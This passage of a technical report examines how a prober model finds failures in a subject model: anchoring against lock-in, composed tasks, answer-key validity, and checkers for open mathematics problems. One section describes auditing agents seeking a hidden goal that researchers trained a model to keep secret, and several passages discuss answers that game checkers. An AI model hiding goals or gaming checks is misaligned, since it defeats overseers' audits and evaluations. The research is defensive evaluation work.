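*Q*(*x*)<sup>*ρ*</sup> · *B*(*x*)<sup>1−*ρ*</sup> · *e*<sup>*γs*(*x*)</sup>,

where *Q* is its current probability, *B* its probability under the base and *s* its score. The number *γ* sets the strength of the feedback, and *ρ* sets how much of the current distribution carries over. When *ρ* is 1, the base drops out of the formula and lock-in can occur. When *ρ* is below 1, each round keeps only that fraction of the distortion built up so far, so the distortion cannot grow without limit.

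If the search starts from the base and scores differ by at most *L*, no item's probability falls below *e*<sup>−*C*</sup> times its base value, where *C* = *γL*/(1 − *ρ*). For example, if *γL* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.9, then *C* is 2 and every item keeps at least 13.5% of its base probability. This guarantee helps little when an item's base probability is already negligible, and anchoring cannot make the prober produce an item whose base probability is zero.

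The formula describes a model that retrains on its own findings, but Avestimehr and colleagues also mean it as a simplified picture of a model that gets earlier findings in its prompt, as a prober with an archive does. It fits that case less well. Lu and colleagues, for example, told their prober to propose something different from the tasks it was shown, which pushes it away from the archive. Even so, the examples may steer its choice of topic and format. One easy form of anchoring is to have the prober write a fixed share of its proposals without seeing the archive. If it writes a fifth of them that way, every task keeps at least a fifth of its original chance of being proposed, but there will be more repeats.

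### New tasks in familiar areas

After 5,000 generations, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals still passed the novelty filter. Lu and colleagues infer that the run had not fully uncovered the subject's capabilities, but the 20% rate directly shows only that the prober had not run out of tasks the filter would accept. At that rate, a new task cost about 45 cents, compared with an average of 34 cents over the whole run, so continuing would have been cheap.

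The filter was fairly permissive. Its instructions allow a task to count as new because of its difficulty or whether the subject succeeded, so a harder version of an archived task could pass. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over as prober, the same filter kept 2,873 tasks from 5,000 generations. Nine of the 46 clusters they formed have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music, storytelling and linguistics. Sonnet seems to have combined one theme with many fields, and the filter accepted the combinations as new. Feedback from the archive may have reinforced the theme, or Sonnet may have tended toward it from the start.

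Lu and colleagues ran the GPT-4o loop three times with different random seeds and mapped the tasks so that similar ones were close together. All three runs covered much the same areas. This suggests that the model and its prompt largely determine which areas a prober explores, and that restarting with a new seed is a poor way to reach new ones. But the researchers ran each seed for only 500 generations and compared the results by eye, so they would have missed differences in rare findings.

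The two findings are compatible because a prober can keep adding tasks in familiar areas for a very long time. Comparing two long runs can show whether this is happening. If the runs share most of their verified discoveries while the filter still accepts a fifth of all proposals, the filter is probably accepting variations on old tasks.

### Variety and starting points

Lu and colleagues did not compare their archive with plain resampling on the same budget. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) made that kind of comparison for a related problem, searching for the best solution a model can find. Their five tasks included packing 26 circles into a square and finding a short route through 100 cities. Every search began with the same first solution and had the same token budget. In the parallel condition, the model repeatedly tried to improve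 that first solution, using the same prompt each time. In the sequential condition, which used 12 versions of an evolutionary search, the model saw its recent solutions and tried to produce better ones.

Parallel attempts usually did better at packing circles, while sequential search usually did better at finding routes. On each task, some of the 12 sequential versions beat the parallel attempts, but which ones did varied by task and model, so someone choosing a version in advance can't count on picking a good one.

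The sequential searches also produced less varied solutions than the parallel attempts, and the variety fell as the searches went on. Sakarvadia and colleagues suspect the earlier solutions in the prompt caused this, which would fit the lock-in result, but they did not test it separately. They measured variety by the average distance between embeddings, which did poorly in Su and colleagues' tests, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

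They then tried to keep the searches varied by rejecting new solutions that were too similar to existing ones. They tested five versions of this filter on five tasks. Only one of the 25 average scores was higher than that of the unfiltered search, and by much less than the margin of error. On the route problem, the best routes found with the two filters that relied on embedding similarity alone were about 3% longer than those found without a filter.

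This is weaker evidence against variety than it seems. The filters clearly increased variety on only one of the five tasks, so we learn little from the experiment about what a large increase would do. Sakarvadia and colleagues also judged each search by its single best solution, whereas a prober should make many distinct discoveries. Rejecting near-copies may not help a search find the shortest route, but it could still help a prober find a wider range of a subject's failures.

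Better starting points helped more consistently. Searches whose first 15 solutions were better tended to end better, so the researchers spent part of the budget on parallel attempts, kept 15 of the best and began the sequential search from those. With a suitable split of the budget, this beat both purely parallel and purely sequential search on all five tasks at the same total budget. A good time to switch was when the parallel attempts stopped improving. Three published search programs also gained between 2% and 21% when they started from the best parallel solution. A much more varied starting set made results worse because it included weaker solutions.

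A prober could copy this by proposing tasks independently at first and then varying the most promising ones. It would need a way to rank tasks, such as by how often the subject fails each one over repeated attempts. A prober that varies only its best few tasks may explore only one weakness in detail, so this approach is better for finding a subject's worst failure than for surveying its weaknesses broadly.

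Different starting points also seem to help groups of agents. In one Anthropic project, research agents worked in separate sandboxes on a method for training models and shared their results through a forum. According to Claw Times, agents without assigned directions soon converged on one family of methods, self-training. Agents with different starting directions kept exploring and performed substantially better. Part of that advantage may have come from the content of the directions, not just their variety.

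### Merging parallel investigations

The best-known result for merged investigations of an AI model comes from Anthropic, which described its auditing agents in July 2025. Researchers had trained the model under investigation to pursue a goal and keep it secret. Boyer's summary describes 53 biases in the model, such as always preferring recipes with chocolate, and the agent had to find their common cause. It could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity.

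A single investigation by Anthropic's auditing agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* gives a range of 10% to 13%. The agent often fixated on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

The two rates come from different budgets. According to Boyer, the combining agent started with ten randomly chosen reports, and each investigation took three to eight hours, so the higher rate required at least 30 to 80 hours of agent time. If single investigations succeed 10% to 13% of the time and are independent, at least one of ten reports will contain the right answer 65% to 75% of the time. That is well above 42%, which suggests that the combining agent often failed to identify the right answer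 when one of its reports contained it. A person reading the same ten reports might have done better.

Anthropic tested this on one planted target, which it had also used while developing the agent, so the rates may not carry over to other models. A single run already had about a one-in-eight chance of finding the hidden goal. Merging raised that chance, but the experiment does not show that it would uncover something single runs almost never find.

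*Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows which parts of an investigation benefit from repetition. The agents inspect video game worlds rather than AI models, but the job is similar. Each world hides a planted fault, such as a wall that players can walk through or a lantern that changes color when nobody is looking. An agent has to reach the fault, trigger it and recognize that something is wrong.

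The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to do this and compared it with Google's much larger Gemini 4 Argon. One run of the small model triggered 65.7% of the faults, against 85.0% for Gemini, and six runs together triggered more than Gemini did. But a single run recognized only 19.0% of the faults it triggered, compared with 61.3% for Gemini, and the pooled reports from six runs still lagged far behind.

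Yang and colleagues solved this by having Gemini review the explorers' recordings. The combined system found 35.8% of the faults with one explorer, at a cost of $0.19 per task, and 55.9% with six, at about $0.70 per task. If the attempts were independent and every fault were equally easy to find, six explorers would have found 1 − (1 − 0.358)<sup>6</sup>, or about 93%. The actual figure is much lower, probably because some faults were hard for every explorer or because the reviewer kept missing them.

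An evaluator can't predict from an average success rate how much repetition will help. A prober that has a 36% chance of finding each failure in any run will find nearly all of them in six runs. A prober that always finds the same 36% of failures has the same average, but its second run adds nothing. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to record which failures each run found.

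## Building harder tasks out of easier ones

A prober that finds the same failures in every run needs different tasks, and harder ones if the subject is strong. A weak prober has trouble writing hard tasks because it must also supply correct answers. One solution is to use *composed tasks*, which link simpler tasks, called *components*, so that the final answer follows from the components' answers. A prober that would fail at a ten-step problem may still be able to confirm ten one-step answers, and a program can combine them.

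### Building a chain

The construction has five steps:

1. Choose components with confirmed answers. The confirmation should come from a program, a trusted dataset or several models that agree, since the prober's own answers may be wrong.
2. Link the components so that a later one needs an earlier result, usually by replacing a number in the later question with a reference to the earlier answer.
3. Compute the final answer with a program that follows the same steps.
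4. Discard chains with invalid links, such as a class of 7.5 children.
5. Test for shortcuts, which are ways to reach the final answer without doing every step.

Two questions from Pratt and colleagues' experiment can illustrate linking. The first is to find the remainder when 2023<sup>2023</sup> is divided by 100, which is 67. The second is to find how many eight-letter strings of A, B and C do not contain "AB", which is 2,584. In the linked version, *X* is the answer to the first question, *n* is *X* − 59, and the task is to find how many *n*-letter strings of A, B and C do not contain "AB". The prober doesn't need a clever way to count them, because a short program can find that *X* is 67 and *n* is 8, list all 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 eight-letter strings, and count the 2,584 without "AB".

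Changing the exponent gives new versions. With 2029, *X* is 63 and *n* is 4, so the answer is 55. With 2024, *X* is 41 and *n* would be −18, so the prober has to discard that version because a string can't have a negative length.

The wording of the link determines how much work the subject can skip. If *n* were one more than the last digit of *X*, it would still be 8, but the subject would need only that digit, which is easy to find because the last digits of the powers of 2023 repeat 3, 9, 7, 1. The subject might also guess that *n* is 8. To test for guessing, the prober can delete the first question and see whether the subject still answers 2,584. The prober can also switch to the version with exponent 2029, where a subject that uses the link will answer 55.

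Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, used this kind of link to make training problems. Subtracting a suitable number restores the later question's original value, so its original answer still holds and nobody has to compute a new one. However, a subject that has memorized the later problem may answer from memory. Xu and colleagues planned about 240,000 chains from 12,000 mathematics problems, and a language model's checks removed about 41,000 of them. An earlier study that used the same checks reported that fewer than 2% of the chains that passed were faulty, but Xu and colleagues did not have people audit their own. Shortcuts seem to have been rare, since the model reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate value in only 0.43% of the attempts they analyzed.

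That test matters because a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, prove that a model trained only on final answers can settle on the wrong sequence of steps if taking the correct step does not make a passing answer more likely.

Linking problems can often produce invalid questions. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) linked pairs of grade-school word problems by using the answer to the first in the second. The researchers had models write 16 solutions to each altered question, then reviewed by hand the questions for which fewer than four solutions gave the expected answer. About a quarter of the questions needed this review.

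### Hiding the steps, or acting them out

In *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) reasoned that if a model can write a hard problem and then solve it, the problem was already within its ability. Their system, CHASE, therefore starts from a known answer and hides it. For example, the answer to one word problem is that Jack has 4 pens. The prober, GPT-4o-mini, adds that Jill has three times as many pens as Jack and asks how many Jill has. The combined problem never states that Jack has 4, so the solver must work that out first.

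Two other models solve each continuation. If either disagrees with the prober's answer, CHASE discards the continuation and tries again from the last good version. It keeps extending the chain until it has between two and eight steps. These models check only one easy step at a time, so they don't need to be able to solve the whole chain.

CHASE builds programming tasks in a similar way. The prober writes many small functions, then a larger one that calls at least four of them. The subject must write the larger function from a description, using a code repository that mixes the useful functions with 100 irrelevant ones. Tests check whether its code works. GPT-4o-mini solved only about 19% of the programming tasks it had written.

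Composition accounts for only part of that difficulty, because Patel and colleagues also discarded many of the tasks that GPT-4o-mini could solve. In programming, they cut 590 tasks to 500 by dropping about half of those it solved. It must therefore have solved about 180 of the 590, or 30%, so most of the tasks were too hard for it even before the selection. In mathematics, they cut about 1,500 problems to 500 by dropping roughly three-quarters of those it solved. It must therefore have solved 80% to 90% of the chains, so composition seems much less effective at making problems hard there.

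CHASE looks better when compared with simpler prompting. The researchers also asked a model to write harder mathematics problems directly and discarded the same proportion of them. Three leading models of 2024 scored 83% to 89% on those problems, compared with 60% to 65% on the CHASE chains. Of 100 directly written problems, 34 had errors such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer. Patel and colleagues did not check every chain by hand and expect that some are faulty too, which would also lower scores.

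In *Explorer-Zero*, the prober builds a task by carrying it out. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, placed a prober in simulated environments, including AppWorld, which imitates everyday apps. It works like this:

1. The prober looks around to find out what the environment allows, then declares a task.
2. It carries out the task. Whenever it completes a meaningful part, it can mark a subtask, and a program saves what has changed in the environment.
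3. It writes the final task description, and the program saves the final state.
4. The environment resets. The subject gets only the description and passes if it produces the same final changes.

The prober has shown that the task is possible, and the answer key comes from the environment rather than the prober's judgment. The saved subtasks also show how far a failed attempt got.

Liu and colleagues used the tasks for training and got better results when the prober acted before writing them. A 30-billion-parameter model completed 29.5% of AppWorld's standard test tasks when trained on tasks the prober wrote from a description of the environment alone. It completed 45.8% when the prober acted first, and 59.7% with subtasks. The first condition also had a weaker answer key, the most common result among several attempts, so the gain may come from better keys as well as better tasks. Tasks that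 are better for training also don't necessarily expose more failures.

This design limits the prober to tasks that it can complete at least once. The prober still has an advantage over the subject, because it can explore first and then choose something it has managed to do as the goal. The subject has to work out how to reach that goal from the description.

Grading against the saved state can also give wrong results. If the description allows several valid outcomes, the check accepts only the one the prober produced. In AppWorld, the check covers only apps that the prober changed and the description mentions, so it would not catch a subject that completed the task but deleted something in another app.

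### When correct parts make a wrong whole

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, give the condition that any composed answer has to meet. Let *f* stand for the correct answer to a question, and let *A* be the rule that joins the answers to the components *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*m*</sub> into an answer to the whole question *x*. The composition is valid if

*A*(*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), …, *f*(*x*<sub>*m*</sub>)) = *f*(*x*).

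In other words, correct component answers must yield the correct answer to the whole.

In their study, a model answers simple questions, a rule combines its answers into labels for harder questions, and the model trains on those labels. Applying the results to a prober's answer keys is an inference, but a reasonable one, because labels and answer keys both depend on whether the combined answer is correct.

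The chance that a composed answer is wrong is at most the chance that at least one component answer is wrong plus the chance that the combining rule fails on correct components. This holds even if the component errors are related. With ten components that are each wrong 2% of the time and a perfect rule, up to 20% of the answer keys could be wrong, enough to account for most of a strong subject's apparent failures.

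Shin and colleagues' experiments show three ways in which composition can fail.

The first is weak components. Small models learned to find routes through single rooms on a grid, and a program joined these routes through corridors to make labels for larger grids. One model started at 79.9% accuracy on single rooms and another at 99.4%. After twelve rounds of training, they averaged 19.4% and 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms. Multiplying the single-room accuracies across the rooms in each grid gives averages of about 25% and 96%, so accumulated error can explain most of the difference between the two models.

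Using a language model's answers as components can be just as risky. When Shin and colleagues had models answer each step of real multi-step questions, the labels made by combining those answers were right 45% of the time for a 2-billion-parameter model and 65% for a 9-billion-parameter one.

The joining rule can also fail. To make long addition problems, the program put shorter ones side by side and joined their answers the same way. That works for 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, which give 1133 + 2244 = 3377. But 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 give 1160 + 2245 = 33105, when the right answer is 3405, because the rule loses the carry from one block to the next. With these wrong answers left in, training improved at first and then got worse. Removing the problems with a carry between blocks fixed this, and the trained model could still solve such problems in tests.

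A filter would do more harm in probing, because if it removed every task with a carry between blocks, the prober could not detect that the subject mishandles those carries. Correcting the rule is better, and it is easy here because a program can add the full numbers.

The last problem is that composition never produces some answers. In another task, models had to find the longest run of one symbol in a string. The program joined two strings and took the longer of their longest runs as the answer. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the rule gives four. Filtering out such cases leaves only correct labels, but no remaining string has a run longer than the longest in its components. Trained models did well overall, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero when a run across the join was three symbols longer than either component's longest run. A prober that composes tasks this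 way will never test those runs, which is a form of the exploration barrier.

### Comparing a chain with its parts

An evaluator may learn little from a failure on a long chain, even with a correct answer key. A subject that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete only about 60% of ten-step chains (0.95<sup>10</sup>) and fail the rest through ordinary slips.

An evaluator therefore has to compare the observed success rate with the product of the component success rates, *p*<sub>1</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*k*</sub>. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* calls the observed rate minus this product the reasoning gap. The evaluator learns something beyond the component results only if the observed rate clearly differs from the product.

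*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind the product. The subject must be as likely to get a component right inside the chain as on its own, and success on one component must be independent of success on the others. The rates must also come from single attempts. If a subject gets each of two components right half the time and has two attempts at each, it will solve both at least once in 56% of cases. But in two attempts at the whole chain, it will succeed at least once in only 44%, because it has to get both components right in the same attempt. An evaluator who multiplied the best-of-two rates would therefore find a 12-point gap even though the subject has no trouble combining the components.

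The link between the easier tasks is also a step. In the string example, the subject has to subtract 59 from 67, so the evaluator should test that subtraction separately and include it in the product.

Small errors in the component rates grow quickly when multiplied. Suppose all ten steps are of the same kind and the subject gets 190 out of 200 such steps right when tested. Its true success rate could plausibly be from about 91% to 97%, so the expected rate for a ten-step chain could be anywhere from 39% to 74%. An observed rate of 45% would then be no evidence of a special difficulty. Shorter chains, or more tests of each component, make the comparison more informative.

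Averaging component success rates before multiplying them also distorts the baseline. Suppose half of a set of two-step chains are easy and half are hard. The subject always solves the components of the easy chains, and solves each component of the hard ones 50% of the time. Its average component rate is 75%, and squaring that gives a baseline of 56%. But it should complete all of the easy chains and 25% of the hard ones, or 62.5% overall. The evaluator should multiply the rates within each chain first, then average across chains.

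Putting two questions in one prompt could also make them harder to answer, even if they aren't linked. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) tested whether the change in format explained the failures by rewriting the separate questions to look like the combined ones, and the results hardly changed. A useful control is to put the same components in one prompt without linking them. If the subject does well on that version and badly on the linked one, the difficulty is in passing results from one component to the next.

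*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions written for the study, such as asking for the capital of Hamlet's country. When given each step separately, the models answered 19 or 20 of the 20 correctly. Multiplying the accuracies of the two steps predicts 19 or 20 correct answers to the full questions, but the models got 11 or 12. When they failed, they typically stopped at the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark".

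Larger models have had similar trouble. *AgentCoMa* (2025) combined a commonsense step with an arithmetic step in each question. Models averaged 51% on the combined questions, 29 points below their results on the separate steps. Most failures were on questions where the same model could solve both steps separately. The gap was as large for models trained to reason as for the others.

### Reading two results against the baseline

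Xu and colleagues wanted problems that a model solves only some of the time, because in their kind of training a model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. Such problems are also useful for probing, since they lie near the limit of what the model being tested can do. Combining pairs of easy problems raised the share of such problems from 5.5% to 28.8%.

It is not obvious what the 5.5% refers to. When a hard problem came first and an easy one second, the success rate "without composition" was 99.8%, which can hardly include the hard problem. The figures without composition therefore seem to describe the second problem alone, though Xu and colleagues do not state this. The success rate for the first problem is missing, so we have to estimate it from how problems of the same difficulty fared in second place:

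| Order of problems | Second problem alone | Linked chain | Rough product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, then easy | 99.3% | 89.2% | 99% |
| Easy, then hard | 66.3% | 57.7% | 66% |
| Hard, then easy | 99.8% | 68.5% | 66% to 81% |
| Hard, then hard | 81.2% | 47.2% | 54% to 66% |

The percentages are consistent with groups of only about 60 to 70 pairs each. Requiring the subject to solve a hard problem first could account for all of the 31-point drop in the third row. The clearest departure is in the first row, where about 8 points of the drop remain unexplained even if 2% of the chains are faulty.

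The same reasoning applies to the rise from 5.5% to 28.8%. The model solved 94.5% of the easy second problems on every attempt. If the first problems were equally easy, it should have failed at least once on 11% of the chains (1 − 0.945<sup>2</sup>), but it failed at least once on 30%. Adding a second problem therefore explains part of the rise, but most of it seems to come from the difficulty of combining the two.

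Xu and colleagues also examined 40 cases in which a model solved both problems separately but failed when they were chained. In 22 of them, the mistake was at the link between the problems. For example, the model computed the intermediate value wrongly or carried the wrong one forward. The mistake was in the first problem in 7 cases and in the second in 11.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, checked more carefully that the model knew the parts. They wrote 390 questions about the dates of historical events, such as what order several events happened in. A question counted only if the model gave the right answer about each fact consistently across different wordings and also answered each related sub-question correctly on its own.

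Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still failed 12% of the questions that combined two facts, 70% of those with four, 79% with six and 81% with eight. The failure rates at four and eight facts are much higher than accumulated recall errors would explain. If the model recalled each fact correctly 95% of the time, it would fail 19% of the four-fact questions and 34% of the eight-fact ones. The eight-fact group includes some questions with eleven facts, but the model would fail only 43% of even those.

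The cause is less clear. The two tests cover the facts but not the operation that combines them. A model may recall eight dates correctly and still be bad at sorting them, in which case sorting would be a weak component that nobody measured. The results are consistent with this. With four facts, Qwen3-8B failed 39% of the questions about which event came after another, but 93% of those that asked for a full ranking. Giving the model the dates and asking it to sort them would settle whether sorting is the problem.

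Much of the failure also depends on how much the models could reason before answering. They were limited to one to four short sentences. Without extended thinking, Qwen3-8B's failure rate rose from 57% with four facts to 92% with eight. When Yu and colleagues allowed it to think at length, the rate stayed between 19% and 29% regardless of the number of facts. On ranking questions, it fell to 4%.

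On questions about which event came after another, the failure rate remained at 53% even with extended thinking. Some of those questions may be faulty. One of Yu and colleagues' examples asks which of four events happened after the signing of Magna Carta in 1215, but both the Black Death and the invention of the printing press did. Another asks which event fell between 1918 and 1969. The design calls for one such event, but the list includes both the discovery of penicillin and the Cuban Missile Crisis. These may just be badly chosen illustrations, but if the benchmark contains similar questions, those questions violate Shin and colleagues' validity condition, and confirming that the model knows each date would not reveal the problem. Yu and colleagues attributed 70 of the 251 failures they reviewed to scoring or formatting.

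Their groups are small, with 19 to 53 questions for most of the important figures, and all the models have 7 to 13 billion parameters. A current leading model may combine eight dates easily, in which case a prober would need longer chains to find its limit.

### New abilities or familiar ones in new combinations

The best evidence that composition can reveal something new comes from training. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that combined two or four facts. Its failure rate on four-fact questions fell from 70% to 25%, while its knowledge of the separate facts hardly changed. When training covered questions with up to six facts, the model failed 72% of eight-fact questions, even with a larger training budget. Including eight-fact questions in training reduced that to 36%. A model's ability to combine facts can therefore change a great deal without any change in its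 knowledge of them, and success at one length is a poor guide to success at the next. Tests of the separate facts would have missed both the improvement and the failures on longer questions.

Shin and colleagues similarly found that learning a text-processing command on its own was not enough for a model to use it well in a sequence. They taught a model 119 commands separately but included only some of them in its training on longer sequences. The model got 88% of test sequences right when all their commands had appeared in the longer training sequences, and 46% when none had.

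The order in which models learn skills is weaker evidence. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tried to use how quickly models learned other tasks to predict how quickly they would learn composed ones. For every model, the predictions were less accurate when based only on simple tasks, which suggests that composed tasks share something the simple ones lack. In 22 of 76 cases, however, a model learned the composed task before at least one of its parts, so a prober can't assume that a subject that fails one part will also fail the composed task.

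Whether a chain tests planning depends on how much its wording reveals about the steps and their order. A linked mathematics problem gives the steps in order, so the subject only has to follow them and track the results. In *Explorer-Zero*, the subject sees the goal but not the subtasks, and must find a workable order while the environment changes with each action. On AppWorld, training with subtasks made little difference on simple tasks but helped considerably on the most complex ones. The gains were largest for Todoist and Splitwise, which appeared in the test only in tasks that also involved other apps. This suggests that such chains exercise the ability to carry information through a long task, which single steps hardly test.

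The argument against composition is that all the components come from the prober. Over training, Liu and colleagues' prober went from marking 0.8 subtasks per task to 2.3, and the subtasks came to depend more on one another. But the prober did not use a wider range of apps, even though it earned a reward for using different ones within a task.

Composition can also produce a very large number of tasks. The 12,000 problems Xu and colleagues started with allow about 144 million ordered pairs. But if a subject fails thousands of these pairs because it loses the intermediate value, those failures count as one discovery.

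Composing tasks can help a weak prober expose failures that appear only when the subject has to combine steps or remember earlier results, even on tasks too long for the prober itself to complete. It does little to reveal weaknesses in skills that the prober did not include. Once a prober has found one kind of failure to link steps, adding components from a new source will probably reveal more than making more chains from the old ones.

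## Tools that check answers the prober could not produce

A new source of components helps a prober only if there is a way to tell whether the subject's answers are correct. A weak prober may be unable to supply the correct answers itself, but for some tasks a program can test whatever answer the subject offers, so nobody needs to know the right one beforehand. Such tasks have a *generator-verifier gap*, meaning their answers are hard to find but easy to check.

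### Asking for two secret primes

The simplest case takes four steps:

1. A program picks two primes at random, such as 5,003 and 7,919.
2. It multiplies them and gets 39,618,757.
3. The prober asks the subject for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 39,618,757.
4. A program multiplies the subject's two numbers and compares the result.

Dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on would find a factor only at the 670th prime, while checking the answer takes a single multiplication. The difference grows quickly with the size of the primes. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly. Factoring their product is so much harder that *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's guide to its collection of unsolved problems, uses factoring as an example of a test for new mathematics. Experts believe that nobody can factor certain large numbers within a set time without a general breakthrough.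 Even a prober that struggles with long division could therefore detect a subject that had made such a breakthrough, by using a tool to multiply the factors the subject gave.

The wording of the question and the choice of primes still matter. Without the words "greater than 1", the subject could answer 1 and 39,618,757. If the program picks 10,007 and 10,009, the product is 100,160,063, which is 10,008² − 1, so a subject that takes the square root finds both primes at once. The same method works on neighboring primes of any length, so a prober that chose them would greatly overrate the subject.

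The two primes are a *planted solution*, an answer the prober knows because it built the task around it. (Planted solutions differ from the planted targets described earlier, which are subjects with a known hidden behavior.) The primes guarantee that an answer exists, so a failure can be attributed to the subject. The check in step 4 does not use the original primes.

When a problem is *open*, the prober can test a proposed answer but has no known answer to compare it with. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called HorizonMath, which includes the problem of finding three Latin squares of order 10 that are all orthogonal to one another. A Latin square of order 10 is a ten-by-ten grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two of them are orthogonal if laying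 one over the other produces all 100 possible pairs of symbols. A program can check any proposed trio almost instantly, but when the paper was written, nobody knew whether such a trio existed.

A planted solution also lets a weak model grade free-form answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of grading one model's answers to hard competition mathematics, measuring each method's agreement with a reliable rule-based grader on a scale where 1 is perfect. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 when it judged the answers unaided and 0.98 when it also had the correct answer. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the correct answer, so the grader's own mathematical ability hardly mattered once it had an answer to compare with.

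### Four kinds of checker

The most familiar of these tools runs the subject's code against tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the *n*-letter strings of A, B and C without "AB", for any *n*. As before, a program can find the right counts by listing every string, this time for *n* from 1 to 10. If the subject can guess that the tests stop at 10, it can pass with a table of ten numbers. Choosing *n* at random from a wider range and keeping the choices secret prevents this. Even then, a pass shows only that the function works on the inputs tested.

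Another kind compares a formula with a number computed to many digits. One HorizonMath problem concerns an integral from physics, roughly 1.77425, for which the source paper gives no exact formula. A computer can calculate the integral as precisely as anyone likes. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This agrees with the integral to 140 digits. The pass mark is 20 digits, or fewer where the reference value is less precise. A wrong formula is very unlikely to match that well by accident, but a subject can make one match on purpose. A fraction that simply writes out the first 20 digits would pass. Wang and colleagues therefore show the subject only the first few digits and have a language model reject answers that use typed-in constants or other forbidden methods.

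When the answer is a constructed object, the checker tests whether it has the required properties. In one HorizonMath task, the subject must write seven rows of six increasing whole numbers, each row starting at 0. Each row has 15 differences between pairs of numbers, and all 105 differences across the seven rows must be distinct. The largest number in the best published arrangement is 112, and the largest in the subject's arrangement must be lower. The checker calculates the 105 differences, looks for repeats and finds the largest number. Any arrangement that meets these conditions passes, whereas a checker that compared the answer with a stored solution would reject every arrangement but one.

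Proofs can be checked with Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a small program, its kernel, can check every step. Whoever sets the task writes only the statement. The subject must then prove either the statement or its negation, so the task is fair even if the statement is false. If the task is instead to find an object and none exists, the subject cannot succeed, because checking a proposed object cannot show that none exists.

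### What AI systems have solved

Collections of open problems test this approach at its most ambitious, since the people who assembled them could not have written an answer key. Four benchmarks use one or more of these checkers:

| Benchmark | Problems | Who chose them | Checker | Solved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonMath | 113, including 10 that people had already solved | AI agents compiled a list, which experts narrowed down | Numerical comparison or a test of the object | 6 of the 103 open problems |
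| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 in July 2026 | Mathematicians proposed them and an editorial board selected | A separate program for each problem | At least 2, and several more by people and AI together |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | The mathematician Thomas Bloom | Lean | At least 6 |
| OEIS Open | 492 | A Gemini model | Lean | At least 144 |

The number of problems in HorizonMath depends on the version. An earlier version lists 101, 91 of them unsolved, and other papers still use that figure. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three open problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort, solved the same three and three more. Two of the six solutions improve on published records, and a program can fully confirm the improvement. The other four are formulas that match a number. The numerical check alone makes them only strong conjectures, but specialists have verified all six solutions. No open-weight model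 solved any of the open problems.

FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI runs, has a stricter entry requirement. Each problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their 668 places. A computer can easily check a table by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026 Epoch AI provisionally marked this problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited a solution to three people and Claude. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes an earlier solution to a 2019 conjecture, which the two mathematicians who posed it had repeatedly failed to prove. Epoch AI later dropped that problem as not notable enough. It also retires solved problems, so it reports no percentage score.

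*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests five models on 68 conjectures, which Bloom picked from 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose conjectures whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the others resolved none. Astra resolved five when given more attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of over $220,000. In November OpenAI's AI proved a sixth, the sunflower conjecture, which concerns patterns of overlap in large families of sets.

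*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) comes closest to what a weak prober would do, because a model did most of the work of setting the tasks. Google researchers had Gemini select 500 of 2,649 open conjectures that people had recorded in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and had a Gemini-based agent translate them into Lean. Their proof-finding system, also built on Gemini, resolved 44 of the 492 that remained after technical exclusions. Adamczewski then tried other models at a similar cost. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 144 according to a second checker. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random subset of 100, with $200 per conjecture instead of $50.

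So Claude resolved at least 100 conjectures that the Gemini system had failed to resolve, even though Gemini had chosen them and written the formal statements. That is good evidence that a model can set checkable tasks beyond its own ability. But people came up with the conjectures, and one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. The 144 solutions may also count as far fewer discoveries in this report's sense, since many could rest on the same skill at proving facts about whole numbers.

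### A proof that people could accept unread

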